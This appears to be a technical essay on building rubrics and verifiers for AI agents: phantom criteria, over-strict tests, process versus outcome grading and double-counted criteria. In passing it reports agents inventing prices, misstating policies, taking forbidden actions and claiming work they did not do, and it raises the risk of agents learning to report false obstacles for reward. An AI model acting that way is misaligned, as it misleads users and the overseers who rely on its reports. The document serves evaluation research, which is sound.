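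Another example is less clear-cut. The user wanted the name and address of the coffee shop nearest to the cheapest well-rated hotel in Jakarta. The run scored 2 out of 8 under the early rubric and 9 out of 9 under the later one. Two phantom criteria, for the total price and the hotel's street address, account for four of the six lost points. The agent lost the other two on identifying the hotel, which the task did require. The later rubric gave full marks for that, so something besides the phantom criteria must have changed.

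The remedy was to tell the model that writes the rubric to include only what the task needs. A later version of the instructions also warns against testing something that is only close to what the user wanted. For example, if the user asks how many people work remotely, a criterion about the number of remote job postings measures the wrong thing.

### Tests that reject correct work

Automatic tests can also be too strict. A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code and checks the result. SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, takes its tasks, and the tests it uses to grade agents, from changes that developers made to real software. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Five software engineers then reviewed each one and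 found that 249 were broken, or 34.1% of the public tasks. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its advice to use the benchmark.

Some of the tests require details that the task doesn't specify. For instance, the task might be to raise an error when a file is missing, while the test accepts only one exact error message. Code that words the error differently fails, even though it meets the task's requirements. According to OpenAI, this happens because developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, so they had no reason to allow for other ways of doing the same job.

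In other tasks, the tests enforce a requirement that the description leaves out. If the requirement is reasonable, the best fix may be to add it to the description. Loosening every test would be a mistake, because many already check too little. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that an incomplete solution could pass.

In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found an over-strict check in SpreadsheetBench v2, which compares an agent's spreadsheets with an expert's. One task asked the agent to audit a workbook and replace typed-in values with formulas where appropriate. The agent replaced the figure 0.053 with a link to a cell containing the same value. The checker counted this as damage to a cell that should not have changed.

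Some unstated requirements are fair. OpenAI's reviewers allowed any that an agent could reasonably work out from the surrounding code. Hasanbeig and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a user asks for a Total column in a sales spreadsheet. One agent writes formulas, and another pastes in the same numbers as constants. The user never mentioned formulas, but the pasted totals will be wrong as soon as someone corrects a sales figure. Hasanbeig and colleagues think the user plainly cares about this, and most spreadsheet users would probably agree. But usefulness alone doesn't justify a requirement, since a link to the Nashville concert would have been useful too. A reasonable test is whether the user would send the work back if it didn't meet the requirement.

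### Whether to look at answers first

It is a good idea to look at some answers before writing the rubric. Someone who has read only the request for a Total column can easily forget about formulas, but will notice the difference after seeing one spreadsheet that uses them and one that doesn't. However, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* recommends writing the rubric from the task alone.

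An early version of the paper's system used a single call to a language model to both write the rubric and grade the run. Because the model could see the run, it tended to write criteria lenient enough for the agent to meet, or criteria that matched what the agent had done. The developers then had the model write the rubric first, without seeing the run, and grade in a separate step. The paper credits better rubric design with about half of the system's improvement in agreement with people, but gives no separate figure for this change.

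A writer who hasn't seen the run can't know what the agent will find. A rubric for buying organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if those are sold out, has to cover both cases. The system marks some criteria as conditional and leaves them out of the score if they don't apply. In one task, the user wanted the cost of a window seat on a direct flight, and the agent got 10 points out of 13, losing three of the four points for the cost. If there had been no direct flights, those four points would have dropped out and the agent would have scored 9 out of 9.

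Shen and colleagues at Meta tested rubrics on a different task, picking the better of two answers. The judge scores each answer with the rubric, and the higher score wins. One test, JudgeBench, has 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding. The other, PPE, has about 10,200 pairs of chatbot answers, with a record of which one people preferred. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which each judge picked the right answer.

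| Rubric | GPT-4o on JudgeBench | GPT-4o on PPE | Llama 3.1 405B on JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B on PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| From the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| After seeing sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| After further splitting, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone did worst in every column, scoring 9 to 24 points below rubrics written after seeing sample answers. Compared with using no rubric, the rubrics informed by sample answers produced a large gain for GPT-4o on JudgeBench but did slightly worse in the other three columns.

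Random guessing would be right about half the time, so 42.9% is worse than chance. Shen and colleagues suggest that generic criteria distract the judge. Ties may also contribute, since two answers that meet the same broad criteria get the same score. The judge also had instructions to consider only the rubric and ignore its own knowledge, so if the rubric left out a crucial fact, the judge was not supposed to use it.

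### Which answers the writer saw

These results are compatible with the advice to write criteria from the task alone, because the models writing the criteria were given different material. In the early verifier, the model was given the run it was about to grade. Shen and colleagues' model was given eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, none from the pair being judged. It could use them to identify how answers to the question tend to differ, but it couldn't shape a criterion to suit either answer in that pair.

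In the refund run, the agent swapped two digits and refunded $42.80. A model that has seen this run might write criteria about the card and the email, which the agent got right, and forget the amount. A model that has seen eight other runs, but not this one, has no reason to leave out the amount to favor this run. It might also notice that some agents split the refund into two payments, and write a criterion that allows or forbids this.

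People can also fit criteria to the answer they are grading, which can make the grade harsher. Abdoli and colleagues' experts wrote the criteria for correct content before seeing any answers, but added penalties afterward for the mistakes in each one. One model answered the banknote question with several nicknames that belong to other sums of money. The expert wrote six penalties for that answer, which brought its score to −26 out of a possible 37. Another expert might have grouped the mistakes into three penalties. The Egyptian experts wrote fewer and lighter criteria than the Iraqi experts and were more generous with passes. Abdoli and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the models' higher scores on Egyptian questions reflects better knowledge.

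Rubricon offers some evidence that criteria based on one set of answers also work on another. It uses sample answers to draft rubrics, then checks each criterion on five answers from a strong model and three from a weak one. It drops a criterion if the weak model's pass rate is more than 10 percentage points higher than the strong model's. Tkachenko and colleagues tested the finished rubrics on separate answers. The rubrics' rankings agreed 9% more closely with rankings from expert-written rubrics than the best rival method's rankings did.

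### Splitting criteria that most answers meet

The last row of the table comes from a method that Shen and colleagues call Recursive Rubric Decomposition. It looks for criteria that are too broad to tell answers apart:

1. A language model reads the task and the eight sample answers and drafts a rubric.
2. A judge applies each criterion to the samples. If more than two of them meet it, the model writes two narrower criteria on the same subject.
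3. Filters remove any criterion that favors a weak model's answers over a stronger model's, and any that contradicts or largely repeats another.
4. The cycle continues until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.

On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20 within three rounds. (Weights that allow for correlation between criteria raised GPT-4o's accuracy there by a further 3.3 points.)

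One JudgeBench question asks whether a court would admit evidence of a student's reputation for dishonesty. The draft rubric required the answer to correctly consider the legal elements of malicious prosecution. The final rubric lists them: a criminal proceeding, an outcome in the accused person's favor, no probable cause, and malice. This criterion isn't atomic, since an answer could mention only three of the four elements. But a judge no longer needs to know the law to apply it, so part of the method's success may come from adding facts to criteria rather than from splitting them.

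The source of the samples made a large difference. With equal weights, the method scored 70.0% with samples from both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 66.6% with Gemini alone, and 57.4% with GPT-4o alone, which was hardly better than using no rubric. Shen and colleagues credit the variety of reasoning styles. A simpler explanation is that Gemini 2.5 Pro is the stronger model and JudgeBench questions have right answers, so Gemini's samples may have supplied facts that GPT-4o lacked.

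The method can also create phantom criteria. One user asked for a sales email that was as short as possible. The draft rubric had seven criteria, including a 100-word limit. The final rubric had 30, without the word limit but with new criteria for an analogy, a case study, industry statistics and an account of the technical methods. An email that met most of them would be long. Shen and colleagues warn that too much splitting can produce criteria that follow accidental features of the samples, which seems to have happened here.

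Looking for criteria that separate answers also suits comparison better than pass-or-fail grading. If all eight sample refund runs leave other orders alone, "No other order changed" doesn't help rank them, but it still belongs in the rubric because a ninth run might change one. When every attempt gets the same verdict on a criterion, Hasanbeig and colleagues re-examine the criterion, but they note that every attempt may meet a safety requirement.

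### Testing the idea on spreadsheets

RubricCraft, like the verifier for computer use agents, comes from Microsoft, but it uses attempts at the task to build its rubrics. A language model drafts a rubric, and a judge applies it to one or more attempts. Another model then checks the rubric for faults, such as a criterion that fails good work or an important difference that no criterion covers, and the system repairs them.

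Hasanbeig and colleagues compared the RubricCraft rubrics with ones that the same model wrote from only the task and the original workbook. The same judge used both kinds to grade 777 workbooks, which three AI models had produced for 259 tasks. In 312 of the workbooks, fewer than 80% of the cells that mattered were correct. The judge passed 29.5% of these 312 when it used the RubricCraft rubrics and 42.6% when it used the simpler ones.

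Most of this gain came from RubricCraft's first drafts rather than from seeing attempts. Its drafting model had more detailed instructions and also saw how an expert's finished workbook differed from the original. In a further test on one model's workbooks, the first drafts passed 32.7% of the wrong ones, compared with 47.3% for the simpler rubrics. Repairing the drafts after looking at a single attempt lowered the rate only to 32.1%.

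Attempts from three different models were more informative than a single attempt. On the 27 tasks where they led to repairs that could be compared, the rubric covered 48.6% of the required corrections, up from 38.5%. AI reviewers checked 19 repairs that the single attempt had not prompted and judged that 11 were improvements, four were harmful and four made no difference. In 11 of the 19 tasks, the expert's workbook was wrong, so a reference answer is worth checking when three independent models disagree with it.

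But RubricCraft had repaired these rubrics using the same workbooks they then graded. The repaired rubrics passed 40.6% of one model's wrong workbooks, up from 32.1%. Some of those may have been correct workbooks that a faulty reference had marked wrong. In other cases, the repair made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made. The advice to keep the graded run away from the rubric's writer is meant to prevent this. A better test would repair the rubrics using three models' attempts, then grade a fourth model's attempts with them.

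### Learning from professional work

The expert's workbook probably helped RubricCraft's drafts, and it didn't come from any of the models under test. Wang and colleagues draw their criteria mainly from this kind of material. They collected 1,723 documents by people in 57 financial occupations, at least 20 per occupation. A language model lists each document's features and keeps those that appear in at least 60% of the documents for an occupation. For example, investment analysts' reports consistently have a section on risks, which a request for a report might not mention.

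Before the analysis, Wang and colleagues sorted the occupations into 30 with familiar kinds of documents and 27 with more specialised ones. By their measure, basing rubrics on real documents rather than on the prompt alone helped little in the familiar group (90.7% against 89.2%) but much more in the specialised group (99.1% against 78.0%). Apparently, language models can list what an ordinary research report should contain but were trained on too few of the rarer documents to do the same for those.

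The 60% rule doesn't separate professional standards from habits. If most reports include a page of stock disclaimers, the rubric may reward an agent for adding one even if it doesn't help the reader. Someone who knows the occupation would still have to decide which common features matter.

### Criteria that change with the agent

Sample answers go out of date as agents improve. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses changing rubrics to improve an agent's harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools and memory. In each round, the agent attempts a set of tasks, and a language model turns recurring faults in the failed runs into criteria. A judge then applies the criteria to every run without knowing which ones succeeded. The system ranks the criteria, mainly by how well they distinguish failed runs from successful ones, and uses the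 top ten to suggest changes to the harness.

The rubric here doesn't decide the agent's score, so it isn't a serious flaw that its writer sees many of the same runs that the judge then grades. The system adopts a change only if the agent does sufficiently better on a separate set of tasks, and the benchmark's own graders measure the final result on a third set. A badly chosen criterion may waste a round, but it can't raise the final score by being lenient.

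Using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the agent averaged 44.2% on the unseen tasks with the original harness and 53.7% after improvement with changing rubrics. The same process reached only 45.8% without rubrics and 44.4% when the system kept its first rubric throughout. Chen and colleagues conclude from the fixed-rubric result that old criteria direct effort toward problems the agent no longer has.

The changing rubric beat the fixed one in all five types of task, so the case for updating the rubric is fairly strong. The evidence that a fixed rubric is worse than none is weaker, because the fixed rubric did better than no rubric in three of the five types. Its lower average comes from losses of 10 points on knowledge work and about 8 on writing code.

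Scores from a rubric that changes every round can't be compared across rounds, because 0.8 in the fifth round would not mean the same as 0.8 in the first. A developer can keep one rubric fixed for scoring and revise another to track the agent's current faults.

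## Grading the result or the steps taken

The four criteria in the refund rubric cover the results of the agent's work: the refund, the email and the untouched orders. The shop might also care about the steps the agent took, and add a criterion such as "The agent looked up the order before paying". An outcome score measures whether the agent reached the user's goal, while a process score measures how well it acted given the circumstances it encountered.

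Grading the result and grading the steps usually lead to the same verdict, since careful work tends to succeed. The verdicts differ when something other than the agent's actions determines the result. Suppose a user asks an agent to add a product to an online shopping cart. The agent finds the right product, but the site requires a login that the user never supplied, so the agent reports this and stops. The agent did all it could, but the cart is still empty. The Universal Verifier from *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* gives this run full marks for process and fails it on outcome.

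An agent can also achieve a successful outcome but get a mediocre process score when it takes a route that nobody planned for. If a user asks for a table through the booking site Resy and the agent books it through OpenTable, the user still has a table. The paper assumes that most users would accept this unless they had said that the site mattered. But the run would lose points under a rubric that gives points for searching Resy, and the paper lists silently switching sites as an agent error.

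### How the Universal Verifier calculates them

The process score comes from a rubric in which each criterion is worth a number of points:

process score = points earned / points available

Both totals count only the criteria that apply to the run. In the shopping example, finding the product might be worth three points and adding it to the cart two. Under the second criterion's description, the judge should give credit for a properly reported login wall, so the agent earns all five points. If the agent had claimed the product was in the cart, it would have lost points.

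The outcome is a yes or no answer to the question "would a reasonable user consider the task done?" The judge checks whether the agent achieved the user's main purpose and allows small flaws, such as rounding $5.95 to $6, but not invented facts or an unwanted warranty bought along with the product. Reasonable users could disagree about whether some answers are complete, such as one that says where the NeurIPS 2025 conference is taking place but leaves out the secondary venue in Mexico City.

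Across three sets of web tasks and two agents, the process success rate was 8 to 24 percentage points higher than the outcome success rate. The gap was widest for a GPT-5-based agent on the WebTailBench tasks, at 63.5% for process and 39.9% for outcome. Bad luck with websites may not fully explain these gaps, because the paper treats a process score of 0.8 or more as a success. An agent can therefore lose a fifth of the points by getting the final answer wrong and still pass.

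### Failures the agent could not control

To score process fairly, the judge has to separate the agent's mistakes from obstacles outside its control. The Universal Verifier penalizes the process score for choosing the wrong product, faulty reasoning, invented information, skipped steps and giving up after one failed attempt. It does not penalize the score for obstacles such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots), a discontinued product, a fully booked restaurant or a search with no matching results.

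The last of these is hard to tell apart from a real obstacle, because the judge must decide whether another attempt would have worked. A menu option may look missing, for example, until someone opens the right submenu. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on this distinction. It divided 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals and had people label every step of an agent's run, including whether the step's subgoal was feasible.

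The best LLM judge nearly matched people at identifying which subgoal a step aimed at, scoring 97.0 against their 98.4 on macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives rare and common answers equal weight. On feasibility, it scored 61.9 against their 91.6. It labeled only 5.1% of cases infeasible, while people labeled 15.3%. With reasoning turned off, the same model labeled 9.7% infeasible, so reasoning made it overestimate feasibility more. A judge like this, used to score an agent's process, would penalize agents for many failures they couldn't have avoided.

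*OSReward* (2026), a test of judges for computer-use agents, discards runs with persistent anti-bot blocks, network failures or frozen screens before people label them, so the remaining failures are more likely to be the agent's own. This suits a test of judges, but a developer who did the same when comparing agents would lose evidence of whether an agent reports an obstacle or makes up a result.

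Keeping blocked runs carries a different risk if the process score is also the reward in training. An agent that earns full marks for reporting an obstacle might learn to report obstacles too readily. The Universal Verifier partly guards against this by checking the agent's report against the screenshots and penalizing giving up early. But penalizing early surrender requires judging whether the task was feasible, which is difficult for LLM judges.

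### Side effects that no rubric foresaw

A rubric can't list everything an agent might do wrong. In one run, a user asked the agent to compare shipping options and delivery times for a coolant sensor on Amazon and AutoZone. The agent also added the sensor to the shopping cart. Nobody had written a criterion against this, because the task didn't involve buying anything.

After scoring the rubric, the Universal Verifier separately checks the run for lasting changes that the user didn't request and the rubric hasn't already penalized. It deducts process points according to how serious each change is. Outcome grading is stricter, since an unrequested side effect almost always makes the run a failure.

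That seems harsh for the sensor, since the user can remove it from the cart in a few seconds, and some shops show the full shipping cost only once a product is in the cart. An agent that completed the purchase would have done far more damage, but a yes-or-no outcome doesn't distinguish the two cases. Still, if an agent has access to a payment card, a developer may well prefer a judge that is too strict about this.

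### The case for grading only results

The main argument for ignoring steps is that most tasks can be done well in several ways. Anthropic warns against checking that an agent made particular tool calls in a particular order, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't expect. It recommends grading what the agent produced instead of the steps it took. For example, a refund agent could find an order by its number or by the customer's email address, and a criterion that requires the order number would lower the score of a good run that used the email address.

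This is a strong argument against prescribing a sequence of steps, but it doesn't apply to a rule that every acceptable sequence must follow. If the shop requires an identity check before any refund, skipping it is an error rather than a creative alternative. Anthropic's own sketch of a refund test includes checking the trace for this step.

Result criteria can also be too narrow. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The run was scored as a failure, although Anthropic thinks the customer got a better solution than the expected one. The airline might disagree, so a rubric has to specify whose goals the task is meant to serve before anyone can grade the result.

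An agent can also score well on steps without doing the job. *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) graded 13 models on 800 financial research tasks with nine measures. The weakest model overall, Qwen-3.5-9B, got a perfect 1.000 both for using few steps and for not repeating tool calls. It called very few tools, and mostly the wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score for tool selection, 0.896 out of 1, but its final answers averaged only 2.65 out of 5 for correctness.

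These results show that step measures can't replace an outcome score, but they can still be useful alongside one. If two agents both find the right answer, a developer would normally prefer the one that makes fewer redundant calls.

### The case for grading steps

One reason to grade steps is to find out where an agent went wrong. If an agent must produce a spreadsheet at the end of a long task, a test of the spreadsheet gives zero whether the agent got stuck at once or just before the end. OSWorld-Pro's step labels show that only 39.0% of Minimax M3's clicks made progress toward a subgoal, compared with 92.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Minimax M3's clicks often failed because they missed the button. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions, which an outcome score would not have shown.

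It's hard to say which step caused a failure. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), graduate students in computer science independently looked for the root cause in long failed runs. Of 310 pairs of answers about the same run, 40.3% named exactly the same step, and 38.1% named steps more than 20 apart. A process rubric is therefore more reliable when it records what went wrong than when it identifies which step caused the failure. Developers can also diagnose failures without counting steps toward the score, by grading the result and reading the traces of failed runs.

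Partial credit is another reason to grade the steps. Anthropic argues that a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer, but fails to issue the refund, is meaningfully better than one that fails immediately. This is true for a developer who wants to know how close the agent is to working, though the customer gets no refund from either agent.

A rubric can also give partial credit without grading the steps taken. Wang and colleagues give credit for completed subgoals, which are results partway through a task. Their approach works best when the subgoals have only one sensible order. They kept only tasks in which each subgoal depends on earlier ones, and an agent that found a shortcut past a subgoal could lose credit for that subgoal.

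The most serious reason to grade the steps is that an agent can break rules on its way to a correct result. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, studied this with τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. They had GPT-5 check the runs that the benchmark had passed for violations, such as a forbidden action, a misstated policy, an invented price or a claim to have done something the agent hadn't done. GPT-5 found at least one violation in between 27% and 78% of these runs, depending on the agent and the setting.

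Counting violations also changed the ranking. On the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by 68% to 61% on the original measure. When successes with violations no longer counted, Kimi led by 27% to 16%. The three authors checked all 131 airline-task successes with reported violations by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. Some of the false alarms were differences in wording, such as "forfeited" for "non-refundable". The check covered only violations that GPT-5 had reported, so it can't show how many GPT-5 missed. GPT-5 was also one of the three agents and had the fewest violations, so it may have under-reported violations in its own runs.

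But many of these violations concern the result rather than the steps. In the airline tasks, misstated policies and invented data made up 35% of the violations for GPT-5, 65% for Kimi and 55% for Mistral. If an agent tells a customer the wrong refund amount, the customer leaves with false information, which is surely part of the result. The refund rubric's criterion about the email would catch this. The benchmark's outcome check was too narrow, and a better one would have caught these violations without grading the steps. Forbidden actions, which made up 24% to 35% of the violations, are a stronger reason to grade steps, because some of them leave the final records looking correct.

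### Adding step criteria that predict results

*DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise between grading results and grading steps. It uses rubrics to train agents on tasks where no program can check success. DRACO has an LLM write the rubrics and instructs it to put outcome criteria first and add behavioral criteria only where they predict outcomes. A behavioral criterion can qualify by catching a failure that outcome criteria would miss, or by showing that an unsuccessful agent was partly on the right track. The instructions rule out rewarding "good process" that has no clear link to results.

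By this rule, "The agent looked up the order before paying" belongs in the refund rubric, because an agent that skips this step is likely to get the amount or the card wrong. "The agent explained its plan before starting" belongs there only if the developer has evidence that explaining helps.

DRACO then uses the verdicts to decide which steps to reinforce:

1. The agent attempts a task six times. GPT-5.4 writes criteria from the task and the attempts, and grades each attempt from its trace. Criteria that no attempt fails drop out.
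2. Each attempt's reward is (passes − fails) / (passes + fails), counting only criteria that apply.
3. GPT-5.4 names the steps responsible for each verdict. A step's quality, q, is the share of those verdicts that are passes.
4. If the attempt's reward is above the group's average, training reinforces each step in proportion to q. If the reward is below average, training discourages each step in proportion to 1 − q.

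Suppose a refund attempt with the wrong amount scores below average. The amount criterion fails and is linked to the payment step. The card criterion passes and is linked to the lookup and the payment, and the email criterion passes and is linked to the email. The lookup and the email then have q = 1, while the payment has q = 0.5. The discouragement weights for the lookup, payment and email are 0, 0.5 and 0, so the update discourages only the payment, whereas ordinary training would have discouraged all three steps.

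Gandhi and colleagues trained the model Qwen3.6-27B on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They compared DRACO with training graded by AppWorld's own tests, which check whether the agent completed the task, and with training graded by one fixed rubric that gave every step equal credit. The table shows the percentage of test tasks that each version completed. None of the versions had trained on τ-bench.

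| Reward in training | AppWorld, normal tasks | AppWorld, challenge tasks | τ-bench, banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 69.4 | 49.7 | 15.8 |
| The true result | 80.0 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1 | 60.5 | 19.4 |
| DRACO | 85.3 | 61.5 | 20.4 |

Surprisingly, the agent trained on a judge's reading of the trace did better than the one trained on the true result. One likely reason is that the true result provides no training signal when all six attempts succeed or all six fail, whereas rubric scores can still differ. But even random rewards raised the score on normal tasks to 74.0%, so some of DRACO's gain may have little to do with the content of its criteria. The study also doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

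The results don't test the rule about outcome criteria, because every version with changing rubrics used the same instructions and Gandhi and colleagues did not train an agent on outcome criteria alone. Their fixed rubric also doesn't follow the rule very closely. The criterion that the untrained agent failed most often was a ban on printing passwords and other secrets, which has no obvious effect on whether a task succeeds.

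A company would still have good reason to want that criterion, which is a weakness in the rule. Most people who ask for a refund are who they say they are, so skipping the identity check rarely changes the result. The check may predict success poorly and still be the most important step in the run. It seems better to include a step criterion if it either predicts the result or enforces a rule the agent had to follow.

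### Why people agree less about process

For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, pairs of annotators graded an agent's runs on 106 web tasks. They judged each run before and after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdicts and reasons. The table shows their agreement with each other on the 103 tasks the paper uses for this comparison.

| Question | Agreement before | Kappa before | Agreement after | Kappa after |
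|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the outcome a success? | 79.6% | 0.57 | 82.5% | 0.53 |
| Was the process a success? | 72.8% | 0.45 | 72.8% | 0.40 |
| Was the process score at least 0.8? | 68.9% | 0.36 | – | – |

Agreement on outcome rose slightly after the annotators saw the verifier's reasons, although kappa fell. Of the 34 outcome verdicts that changed, 31 went from success to failure, which made successes rarer and probably lowered kappa. Agreement on process didn't improve. With so few tasks, each kappa has a standard error of nearly 0.09, so chance could account for part of the gap between outcome and process, but process was lower than outcome in every comparison.

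Disagreement between annotators matters more for some uses of a process rubric than for others. The annotators' process scores for the same run differed by 0.21 on average, so one might pass a run with 0.9 and the other fail it with 0.7. A developer who uses the score to accept or reject single runs, for instance when choosing training examples, will often get a different decision from a different grader. Averages are more reliable, because the error in a grader's average over 100 runs is only about 0.02 if the differences are random and not due to one grader's leniency. The disagreement also limits how well anyone can check an LLM judge against people.

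The paper concludes that process is inherently more subjective than outcome. Other evidence suggests that much of this subjectivity comes from asking broad questions. In OSWorld-Pro, two people independently labeled each step. Their kappa was 0.99 on which subgoal the step aimed at, 0.94 on whether it completed the subgoal, 0.87 on whether it made progress, and 0.85 on whether the subgoal was feasible. In *ClawTrack* (2026), three experts scored individual turns of agents' runs on four qualities, using a five-level scale that described the behavior for each level. Their kappa was 0.874.

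Both studies had favorable conditions. OSWorld-Pro's annotators had relevant experience and had passed tests, and the project removed tasks with unclear goals. ClawTrack's experts practised together before scoring, and they scored only 50 turns. Narrow verdicts also leave open how much each one should count toward the score for a whole run. Even so, a shop grading its refund agent's conduct would do better to ask whether the agent looked up order 4417 and checked the customer's identity before paying than whether it handled the request carefully.

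## Criteria that count the same fault twice

Judges agree more when a rubric replaces one broad question with several narrow ones, but narrow criteria also make it easier to penalize one mistake several times. Adding up the verdicts assumes that the criteria are independent, but two criteria can be related in three ways:

- They overlap if they test the same property, as "The amount of the refund is right" and "The refund equals the order total" do.
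- They form a cascade if an error on one makes the other fail, although the agent made no further mistake.
- They are correlated if their verdicts tend to rise and fall together across many runs, for whatever reason.

Overlap and cascades both cause correlation between criteria, but correlation alone doesn't show that a rubric counts anything twice. A capable agent may both refund the right amount and write a clear email, which are separate merits.

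Overlap differs from a cascade in whether a run could pass the earlier criterion and fail the later one. If two criteria fully overlap, no run could do this, so deleting one of them loses nothing. In a cascade, an agent could, for example, refund the right amount and then leave it out of the email. Both criteria then belong in the rubric, and the double counting has to be fixed in their wording or in the scoring.

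### How extra criteria change a ranking

Suppose two agents handle the refund for order 4417, one in run A and the other in run B. Run A refunds $42.80 instead of $48.20 and reports $42.80 in the email. Run B refunds the right amount to the wrong card and also changes another customer's order. Under the original four criteria, run A fails only on the amount, while run B fails on the card and the other order.

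Someone then adds the criteria "The refund equals the order total" and "The agent refunded neither too much nor too little". Run A now passes three of the six criteria, and run B passes four.

| Rubric | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Original four criteria | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| One restatement of the amount added | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Two restatements of the amount added | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Original four, but the email must say "$48.20" | 0.50 | 0.50 |

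With k restatements, run A scores 3/(4 + k) and run B scores (2 + k)/(4 + k), so one restatement ties the runs and a second reverses their ranking. Run B's score rises even though the agent did nothing better. With two restatements, the amount counts three times as much as another customer's order, although nobody decided that it should.

The last row shows a cascade. The original email criterion compares the email with the ledger, so run A passes it by reporting $42.80. If the criterion is changed to "The email states $48.20", run A fails two criteria for the single mistake of refunding the wrong amount. The new wording also rewards a false email. An agent that refunded $42.80 but told the customer $48.20 would score 0.75, which is higher than run A's score with an accurate email.

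This mistake is easy to make when following Mehta and colleagues' advice to put the correct answer in every factual criterion. That works for the refund criterion. The correct answer for the email criterion depends on what the agent did earlier, so someone has to fill it in from the ledger after the run.

### Finding restatements

A program can find criteria with identical wording, but most restatements use different words. *CriterAlign* (2026), a method for judging which of two pieces of code people would prefer, has a language model compare each new criterion with those already accepted. The model marks the new one redundant if it has the same intent as an existing criterion, is a strict subset or superset of one, or has at least 70% of its meaning covered. By this rule, "be concise" and "avoid unnecessary verbosity" are the same criterion. *APTER* (2026), a training method that uses rubrics,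 has an auditor model group the criteria that test the same step, then label every criterion as keep, modify or delete.

If a rubric already contains "The report discusses risks", CriterAlign's rule about subsets would reject "The report discusses currency risk" as a new criterion. But if the task needs the narrower criterion, it's better to add it and delete the broad one.

Reviewing criteria one at a time won't find overlap. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) inserted known faults into 60 expert-written rubrics, then had a language model play a panel of specialists and say whether each criterion was essential to the task. Duplicating criteria left these ratings largely intact, which makes sense because a copy of a good criterion is also a good criterion. A separate measure of similarity between pairs of criteria detected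 the duplicates and didn't respond to any of the seven other faults in the wording or selection of criteria. However, deliberate copies are probably easier to detect than accidental overlap.

Another option is to keep the restatements but group them. If the three criteria about the amount form one group, and each group counts for a quarter of the score, run A gets 0.75 and run B gets 0.50 again. Grouping corrects for restatements, but it doesn't seem to improve rubrics in general. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared different ways of combining the same verdicts on the same criteria. With one judge, a plain weighted sum picked the better of two answers 73.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for a tree that grouped criteria by topic. With another judge, the figures were 73.0% and 71.3%.

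### The case for keeping restatements

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, deliberately keep most criteria that restate others. They have a language model write criteria in five roles (user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist) and weight them from 1 to 3 in each role. They then pool the criteria and delete only word-for-word duplicates. They don't merge similar criteria because that would require another judgement by a language model, which may be biased, and because a requirement that several roles name may be important.

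When a language model consolidated the pooled criteria, accuracy at picking better answers fell with all five models tested, by 5 to 15 percentage points on RewardBench-2, a test of judges, and by 8 to 14.6 points on JudgeBench. The consolidating model also had instructions to remove conflicting criteria, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from merging restatements. But it does show that careless consolidation can do more harm than the overlap it removes.

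The argument from agreement is weaker, because the five roles are not independent. The same model plays all of them and is given the same sample answer each time, so it may repeat a requirement even if the requirement isn't important. The method also counts a requirement once if two roles word it identically, but twice if they word it differently. If agreement is a sign of importance, identical wording should not reduce a requirement's weight.

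One of their own rubrics shows the effect. A user asks for an analysis of the investment strategy and history of every company listed on the NASDAQ. One criterion rewards acknowledging that covering every company is impractical, and another rewards acknowledging that the request is too broad or infeasible. Each has weight 3 out of a total of 25, so an answer can earn nearly a quarter of the score with a sentence or two admitting this. That may be the right emphasis for this question, but it arose because the exact-match filter kept both versions of the same idea.

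A developer who thinks agreement matters can merge the restatements into one criterion with a higher weight. In the refund rubric, one criterion about the amount with weight 3 produces the same scores (0.50 for run A and 0.67 for run B) as three criteria with weight 1 each. The weight is now visible, so someone at the shop can ask whether a refund that is $5.40 short is really three times as bad as changing another customer's order. That question would probably never come up if the restatements were scattered through a rubric of 30 criteria.

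A better reason to keep several wordings is that a judge may misread one of them. Three verdicts on the same property can average out some of the judge's errors. But a developer can get this benefit by asking the judge all three questions, taking the majority verdict and counting it once.

### Judging each step on what the agent knew

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* handles cascading errors by scoring each criterion on whether the agent acted reasonably given what it knew at the time. In one task, a user wanted a list of the members of NSYNC and Backstreet Boys, and the net worth of the member with the longest last name. The agent chose Timberlake, which has ten letters, and missed Kirkpatrick, which has eleven. It lost points for identifying the wrong person, but not on the net worth criterion, because it did find Timberlake's net worth.

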